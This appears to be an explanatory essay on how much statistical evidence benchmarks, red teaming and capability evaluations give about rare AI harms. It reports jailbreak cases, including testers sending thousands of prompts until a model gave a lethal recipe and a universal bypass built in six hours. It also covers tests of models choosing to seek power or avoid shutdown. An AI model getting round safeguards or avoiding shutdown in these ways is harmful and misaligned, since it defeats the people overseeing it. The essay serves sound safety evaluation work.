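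The bound is still worth publishing, because readers easily mistake "no failures observed" for "no failures". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical statisticians came to recommend upper bounds for surgical and drug complications that had not yet occurred. A two-sided interval, the convention used in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), would raise the AdvBench bound at 95% confidence from 0.57% to 0.71%.

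### What the zero covers

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so prompts that an evaluator wrote from a few templates support a weaker bound than the same number of independent prompts. It also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, 0.57% is the bound on the rate of detected failures, and the bound on the rate of all failures is 0.57% divided by 0.8, or about 0.72%.

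Whether a test finds failures also depends on how many replies the evaluator collects for each prompt. Language models choose words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries to five openly available models, without any tricks for getting past refusals. When they took one reply per query, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the queries. When they sampled 10,000 replies per query, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the queries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

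With that many replies, even a very good grader could produce such results by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the queries. But false alarms probably don't explain most of the Llama result, because a grader that made them equally often on every model would have pushed Olmo's share above 17.9% too. A bound from one randomly sampled reply per prompt is valid for people who ask once, but it understates the risk from an attacker who can retry many times.

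The model's settings also matter. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sampled replies to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. They observed no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The bound from the first run would not apply to a product that ran at the higher temperature.

Nazeri and colleagues also developed a way to show that a clean result came from too small a sample. Their program searches the tree of possible replies to a prompt, favoring branches that look harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply, given the classifier's definition of harm. If the bound is above zero, the model can produce such a reply, even if thousands of ordinary samples contained none. The search can miss harmful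 branches, so a bound of zero doesn't rule out harmful replies.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound tells a developer which failure rates the test excludes. It does not tell the developer how much more confident to be that a model is safe. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and fails at a rate p_u, or that it is acceptably safe and fails at a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

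likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The odds that the model is unsafe, given the test result, equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur mostly sets p_s at half of p_u, on the grounds that safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction in harm.

If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe model on 0.5%, the unsafe model is 0.073 times as likely as the safe one to pass a 520-prompt test with no failures. A clean result therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe almost fourteenfold. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would go from a 50% chance that it is unsafe to 44%. Passing is weak evidence of safety when the harm is this rare, because even an unsafe model will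 usually pass.

If a harm is half as common, an evaluator needs about twice as many prompts. The table gives Kaur's figures for two standards. Under the first, an unsafe model should have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Under the second, a clean result should cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Prompts for less than a 5% chance of a clean result | Prompts for a tenfold cut in the odds |
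|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench is large enough for both standards in the top row. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is too few for either standard at 0.1%.

Kaur turns this into a boundary between harms that a benchmark can certify and harms that it cannot. Let N be the largest number of independent prompts an evaluator can afford, r the safe rate as a fraction of the unsafe one, and τ the highest likelihood ratio that would count as good enough. The boundary is then approximately

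p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Above this rate, some affordable number of clean prompts meets the standard. Below it, none does. With 100,000 prompts, r at one half and a requirement only that the odds be halved, the boundary is about one failure in 72,000 requests. A tenfold cut in the odds moves it to one in 22,000, and a hundredfold cut to one in 11,000. (The choice of τ depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model.)

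The boundary is less absolute than the word "impossible" in Kaur's theorem suggests. A budget of a million independent prompts would lower it tenfold, and attackers who adapt to the model's replies may learn more from each attempt than a fixed list can. Changing r so that "safe" means a failure rate of practically zero, instead of half the unsafe rate, would only halve the boundary. For a failure that happens once in ten million requests, neither this change in definition nor ten times the budget would make the benchmark adequate.

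Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. Nobody has good measurements for categories such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The formulas therefore give the size of test a developer would need if the rate were 0.01%, but they can't be used to establish whether that is the actual rate.

The 5% standard limits the chance that an unsafe model gets a clean result, meaning no failures. This is easily confused with the chance that a model with a clean result is unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe models are. Suppose that unsafe models fail on 1% of requests and safe ones on 0.5%, and that a developer runs 299 prompts. An unsafe model then has a 5.0% chance of a clean result, and a safe one has a 22.3% chance. If half of all candidate models are unsafe, 18% of those with a clean result will be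 unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, the figure is 67%. Requiring zero failures would also reject 78% of the safe models.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

If the test records exactly one failure in n prompts, the likelihood ratio becomes

(p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

The table compares the two results for 520 prompts, again with the safe rate set at half the unsafe rate. Ratios above 1 are evidence that the model is unsafe.

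| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Likelihood ratio with no failures | Likelihood ratio with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.995 |

Kaur calculates that, in a test of 520 prompts, finding a failure and finding none are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, finding a failure is stronger evidence, and the gap grows quickly as the rate falls. At 0.01%, finding a failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while finding none lowers them by less than 3%. The rate at which the two results are equally strong is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

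Kaur describes a clean result as stronger evidence than a single failure when the unsafe rate is above the crossing point. This is correct but can mislead, because a single failure stops being evidence of danger once the unsafe rate reaches twice the crossing point. With an unsafe rate of 1%, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures from an unsafe model and two or three from a safe one. One failure is fewer than either, so it also favors the safe hypothesis, though less strongly than zero failures would. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence of safety than a single failure is of danger only when the unsafe rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

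One failure is weak evidence at the bottom of the table partly because of how Kaur sets up the hypotheses. If the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, one failure can at most double the odds that the model is unsafe, but if it fails a hundred times less often, one failure can multiply those odds by almost 100. A reproducible failure is close to decisive evidence against a claim that the model cannot produce the harmful output at all, though its strength depends on how often the evaluators' procedure yields a false positive. When the output is rare, a test with no failures is almost no evidence for that claim, however many prompts the evaluators use.

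### Forecasting from near misses

A pass or fail mark discards a lot of information. Two models may both refuse a harmful request in a test, even if one had a one-in-a-billion chance of answering it and the other had a one-in-ten chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in probability to estimate risks in deployments much larger than the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

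They start by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it will show the harmful behavior. They then look only at the queries with the highest probabilities and ask how fast those probabilities rise as the set of queries grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers an answer. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, after converting each probability p into a score:

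ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel assumption means that the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (One line of the paper prints b with the opposite sign, which does not follow from the line before it.)

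In an invented test of 1,000 queries, with a line fitted to two points instead of ten, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The scores are −2.91 and −2.22, which gives a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. For 100,000 queries, Q is −0.83 and the probability is 10%. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds, from one in 100,000,000 to one in 10,000 within the test, then to one in 100 at 10,000 queries and one in 10 at 100,000. A conventional test with one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, yet the forecast is that a set of 100,000 will contain a query that produces a failure in one reply out of ten.

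Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each query gets one reply, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. With many queries, aggregate risk can be high even if each elicitation probability is low.

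### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with the results on up to 90,000 others. For speed, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of judging whole replies. The rival method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

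The method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the rival. The method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. For behavior frequency, the method was off by a factor of about six on average, while the bell curve was typically off by a factor in the thousands. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the rival. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they could falsely reassure a developer that a model is safe to release.

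A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the change 75% of the time. The error was smaller partly because the team sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and so could not measure probabilities much below one in 500. This left less room for a forecast to be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

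They also tested multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a business gives a model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Choosing an answer to a question is different from taking the action it describes.

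These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test, and the queries in both came from the same source. A real product could require extrapolating to a deployment a million times larger than the test, with users whose queries nobody has yet collected.

### What breaks the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions that the method depends on. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the highest score in the test. If the real tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast will be too low. The second is that the test contains every kind of query that will produce the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If those prompts belong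 to a kind that the test lacks, the line fits only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast doesn't account for the others.

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, fitting the line to ten scores in the standard way tends to make the forecast too high, because of chance variation in the scores. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated, which is the more cautious error. On real data, however, Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a narrow and fairly mild harm, but nothing about it suggests that forecasts of grave harms would be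 more accurate.

Forecasts become even less accurate when the test queries and deployment queries come from different sources. In an experiment where users tried to extract a secret password from a model, the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The forecast's squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, more than quadrupled.

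Their remedy is to train the model until its failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and, with a gentler version of the training, by 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs safeguards, such as a rule against raising risk scores. Without that rule, it made the model more predictable by making it less safe, and the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

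### Making rare failures common on purpose

Another way to get past the bound is to produce rare failures deliberately and correct for their increased frequency. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity as it writes, then sample that version's replies to a query. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For example, a reply with a probability of one in ten under the unsafe version and one in 100,000 under the original counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Averaging the weighted results over all the samples gives an estimate of the original model's failure probability for that query.

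The method estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. The unsafe version must also fail in the ways that the original would, or the estimate will converge slowly and can be misleadingly low until it does. The result applies to only one wording of one query, and the same researchers found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

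*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a very rare event using only the model's replies. The method breaks the event into a series of less rare ones. An evaluator finds the worst tenth of replies, searches near the prompts that produced them, finds the worst tenth of the new replies, and so on. If three such rounds produce a set in which 20% of replies reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The team used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies.

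The prompts in that study came from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of words. This gives every model the same well-defined test, but few people write prompts like these to a chatbot, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as rates in deployment.

### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the reliability required of critical software was often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of software for the most critical roles did not usually demonstrate rigorously that they had achieved it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that the paper grew out of requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour.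 By the rule of three, supporting such a claim through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for automated cars. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. Depending on the type of harm and the comparison, they estimated that testing would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

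Running a test prompt costs AI developers far less than driving a test mile costs carmakers. But carmakers can test on the roads their customers will use and compare the results with the measured death rate for human drivers. For most of the gravest AI harms, there is no representative set of requests to test with and no agreed tolerable rate of harm.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025), a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except how far it has driven without an accident. He argues that nobody would put such a car on the road without many precautions, which justify some confidence before the first mile. He and his colleagues therefore asked how much accident-free driving should add to that confidence. They found that strong claims remained hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving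 depended heavily on confidence before it. In the 299-prompt example, likewise, the same clean result leaves an 18% chance of an unsafe model from one starting level of confidence and a 67% chance from another. A developer who cites a clean test for a rare harm therefore also has to justify the starting level of confidence with evidence from outside the test.

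## What red-team findings and failed attacks show

Developers often use red teaming to look for further evidence. Red teamers can adapt their requests to a model's replies, so they can find failures too rare for a fixed list of prompts to reveal. Finding no failures supports a much narrower conclusion than finding one does.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that examines AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, so the testers sent it thousands of automated prompts until it supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. If they had stopped at the first refusal, they would have recorded a safe reply. If the recipe is accurate and the testers can reproduce the result, it proves that the system can fail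 this way. If the thousands of prompts had also failed, the institute would have learned only that this testing program, with this many attempts and this kind of access, had not found a way in.

### How far one finding reaches

A single failure may be a fluke of one conversation or a method that works on almost anything. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, is mainly interested in the second kind. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he describes a universal jailbreak (called a universal bypass below) as a way past a model's safeguards that users can apply consistently throughout a harmful process that takes many interactions. A model that once says something toxic has also failed, but people can do little with that failure.

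In June 2026, days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic responded to a bypass that the government had raised with it. The company called the potential bypass narrow and non-universal, and said that the level of capability it displayed was widely available from other models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both claims are consistent with a safeguard having failed. The first limits how much an attacker could do with the failure, and the second limits how much the attacker would gain over using another model. A red team that reports only that it bypassed a safeguard leaves both of these limits unknown.

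### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams traditionally collected examples of failure. Increasingly, they also report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a grader judged successful. Developers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rates often do not support such claims.

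Under one framework, what an attack success rate measures depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts and on a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and what the attackers know and can do. Most published rates count the share of harmful requests that attackers eventually got answered, not the share of attempts that worked. The same model could therefore have a rate of 5% against novices who try once and 80% against specialists who try a thousand times.

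Comparing two systems by their attack success rates is sound if two conditions hold. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Medical researchers would not compare three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one, however many patients they had. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures those quantities accurately.

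Huang and colleagues broke the first condition when they compared two attack methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one, but they collected 392 replies to each request with their own method and had a scoring model pick the most promising, while the older method got one reply. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller version of Llama 2 a set of 160 requests exactly as written, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies unusually varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had got 31% with one reply each and 88% with the best of 17 attack methods. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of that method's apparent advantage may come from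 repetition.

The same 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on two OpenAI models, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

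Grading errors can also distort these comparisons when they differ between systems, even if the grader's overall accuracy is the same for both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, but a grader that is right 80% of the time on each system produces measured success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

News coverage makes looser comparisons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares Anthropic's own figure of 96% of attacks prevented in tool use (99.4% with extra safeguards) with Fujitsu's finding that about 20% of its attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-5. The article acknowledges that the metrics and attack methods differ but still treats the gap as a sign that Anthropic has hardened its models more, when Fujitsu's attacks may simply have been stronger.

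A comparison of two models can be unfair even when both face the same attacks and the same grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% (95% interval 53.9% to 64.1%). OpenAI explains the older models' low scores by noting that attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. The attacks were therefore selected for working on models like Sol rather than on Astra. Some gap would appear even if both models were equally easy to break with attacks tailored to them, and the confidence intervals do not account for this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives both refusal rates without the explanation.

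OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol. A second test in the system card supports this claim better than the first. The attackers in that test responded to each model's answers over several turns, and OpenAI had not used those attackers in training. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too.

### What retries do to a rate

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

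1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 98% after 392, the number of attempts in the Llama comparison. A developer can therefore describe the same safeguard as 99% effective against a single attempt or as more likely than not to fail within 100.

The formula requires the chance for each request, and using an average over requests instead can give a badly wrong answer. In an example from the system card, the security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

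If attempts are independent, Astra's attack success rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 8.5% to 45%. It would stay at 8.5%, the rate at 15 attempts, if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest. It would reach 45% if all scenarios are equally vulnerable, with each attempt having a 0.59% chance of success. For Sol, the range is 27% to 88%. The ranges overlap, so the results at 15 attempts do not show which model would hold up better against an attacker who tries 100 times.

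Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to work, while a provider may suspend the account of someone who keeps trying. OpenAI's multi-turn test avoids any assumption about independence by directly measuring how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, for different values of n. This is more useful than a single rate because readers can look up the result for the number of attempts they are worried an attacker might make.

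### How much a failed campaign is worth

Learning from refusals also changes what counts as one trial. The bound for a test with no failures assumes independent prompts, but an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. Kaur therefore counts whole campaigns as trials in adaptive red teaming. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would make one long failed search look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

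How much a failed campaign should change a belief depends on two rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The values below are Kaur's illustrations, not estimates for any real procedure.

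| Failed campaigns | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.92 bits |
| Any number | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 bits |

In the first row, an unsafe model would withstand the campaign one time in ten and an acceptable model nine times in ten, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. In the second row, the attackers are just as good at breaking unsafe models but also break most acceptable ones, so five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one in the first row. In the third row, the campaign is equally likely to fail against unsafe and acceptable models, so its failure is no evidence of safety.

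An attack success rate resembles only q₁, so a reader cannot use it to determine which row applies. To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, which in this case is a model known to have the weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

A few control runs would not be enough to estimate the rates precisely. Suppose a team succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against a weak reference model and one of ten against a strong one. The point estimates are the 0.9 and 0.1 of the first row, but the 95% intervals run from about 56% to almost 100% for q₁ and from almost 0% to about 45% for q₀. At the least favorable values, 56% and 45%, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a fifth. Automated red teams can narrow these intervals by repeating a campaign hundreds of times. Human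 teams mostly cannot, and people who have already broken the reference model once would start the next campaign with what they learned.

Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. No known model resists every attack. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. "Safe enough" therefore has to mean that a model resists a stated amount of effort. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which is cautious because it understates the evidence.

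### Two assessments from 2026

When the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, experts developed a universal bypass in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the bypass drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in multi-step tasks. This is conclusive evidence that the safeguards on the tested version could be bypassed. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked. The final version may be much harder to bypass than the tested one, or only slightly harder.

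The time testers take to find a bypass depends partly on their access. For earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, model variants with certain guardrails removed, the reasoning of its safety monitors and the option of having individual protections switched off. Testers with that much help may find a bypass sooner than an outsider would, so their success can overstate the danger from ordinary users. If they fail, that is better evidence that the safeguards are strong than an outsider's failure would be.

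OpenAI published a more detailed account and a more favorable conclusion for GPT-6 Astra. Its own red team, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, took three approaches. First, it retested old bypasses and found no material regressions, and none of the previously reported cyber bypasses produced a qualifying attack on a benchmark of software exploits. Second, it tried systematic variations on known attacks, which also failed on that benchmark. Third, it searched for new methods and found additional bypasses that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI introduced measures against them. One measured part of the automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 23 years, excluding compute for the attacking models.

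Four private red-teaming firms also tested Astra. Unlike ordinary users, they received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria, which required that the bypass allow prohibited behavior and leave the model able to do the task.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI considers it likely that some universal bypasses exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. In *Path to Astra*, published two days before the card, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

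The evidence supports the claim about effort to some extent. Old bypasses stopped working, and four experienced teams with extra information failed. But the 200,000 GPU-hours are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they are the total for a search that succeeded. The system was very resistant if the first new bypass appeared after 190,000 hours, but if it appeared after 500, the total is a poor measure of how hard the system was to break. The card gives neither the time to the first bypass nor the number found. A falling rate of discovery would also be some evidence that few easy bypasses remained.

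The card does not give the four firms' hours or their success rate on a system with a known weakness. OpenAI could have measured that success rate with little effort by having the firms try to rediscover bypasses its own team had found, on a version without the fixes. Their failure on the repaired version would be impressive if all four had found those bypasses but would mean very little if none had.

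### What "no universal bypass in N hours" supports

If a team searches for N hours without finding a universal bypass, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, the calculation for clean tests applies with hours in place of prompts. It gives 95% confidence that the average search time is at least about N/3. A comparable team could therefore still need only ten hours on average to find a bypass in a system that withstood 30 hours of searching. This is a rough guide, because the chance of success probably changes over time as teams learn the system and later run out of ideas.

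The same 30 hours are much better evidence for a relative claim. A system that this team could break in six hours on average would survive 30 hours less than 1% of the time. A developer whose system survives 30 hours can reasonably say that it is harder to break than that weaker system, provided that the team has shown it can break weak systems that quickly.

Effort-based measures are most useful for relative claims. Every system the AI Security Institute has tested failed, so a pass-or-fail mark would not distinguish between them, but the effort needed to break them does. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. He also reports that bypasses for biological misuse took 5 hours,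 while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, a difference that an overall failure rate could hide. The extra hours also deter casual attackers and give the provider more time to notice an account that keeps probing.

These times are hard to estimate precisely. If each end of a 40-fold difference came from a single search, and each search had a constant hourly chance of success, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to 1,560. Using several independent teams per model would make this interval much narrower. The people and tools also change between tests. Davies observes that attacks become more sophisticated as defenses improve, and OpenAI says that its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing. The institute's trend is more impressive as a result, since later models took longer to break despite better attackers, but an old time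 overstates how long the same system would last today.

The more serious objection is that many people will look for bypasses after release, and they can share what they find. If a bypass takes a skilled team 300 hours on average, and 100 such teams each spend 10 hours looking, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. Once that team shares the method, the next user needs only minutes. Hours of expert search are therefore a fair measure of protection against one attacker working alone, but protection against a community of attackers depends more on how quickly the provider finds and closes a working bypass, which a pre-release search does not measure.

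An effort figure also applies only to the configuration the team attacked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its surrounding software and its users change. They recommend that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For a claim about hours of resistance, the assumptions would include the safeguard version, the testers' access and the best attack tools available at the time. The claim would lapse as soon as someone publicly shared a bypass.

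## Capability evaluations and claims that a model cannot do something

Bypassing a model's safeguards is dangerous only if the model can do serious harm, which developers test with capability evaluations. If the model performs badly enough on them, a developer may argue that it would be acceptably safe even without safeguards. That argument depends on showing that the model lacks a capability, which is much harder to support with evidence than a claim that it has one.

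### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model's score is a lower bound on its ability. To support a claim that the model cannot do something, evaluators need an upper bound, which is the highest score that anyone covered by the claim could get from it.

Barnett and Thiergart use CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to show how far a test result can fall below what a model can do. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then tested the same model with new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A confidence interval around the original 5% would not have accounted for this error, because such an interval covers uncertainty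 from the choice of tasks, and the error came from the setup.

Barnett and Thiergart reject upper bounds on capability because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. They add that a model which narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material it reads during the task.

Abilities that an evaluation misses matter less for misuse than for harm a system causes on its own, because evaluators of misuse only need to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. But evaluators lose their advantage in access if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

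### Bringing out a model's ability

In its July 2026 *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to elicit a model's abilities at a level relevant to the evaluation's purpose. For a claim that a model cannot do something, the relevant level is that of the most capable user the claim covers.

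The guidance recommends dividing the test items into three sets. Evaluators explore the model's behavior by hand on two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and report results only on the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at while tuning. The guidance lists reporting results on the tuning items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Doing so inflates scores because some adjustments will suit only those items.

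Inflated scores are a serious problem when comparing two models, but less so for a claim of inability, because they make the developer more cautious. Splitting the tasks also makes such a claim harder to support, because the final set is small. If an evaluator holds back 25 of 100 tasks and the model solves none of them, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, even with the setup unchanged. The guidance treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

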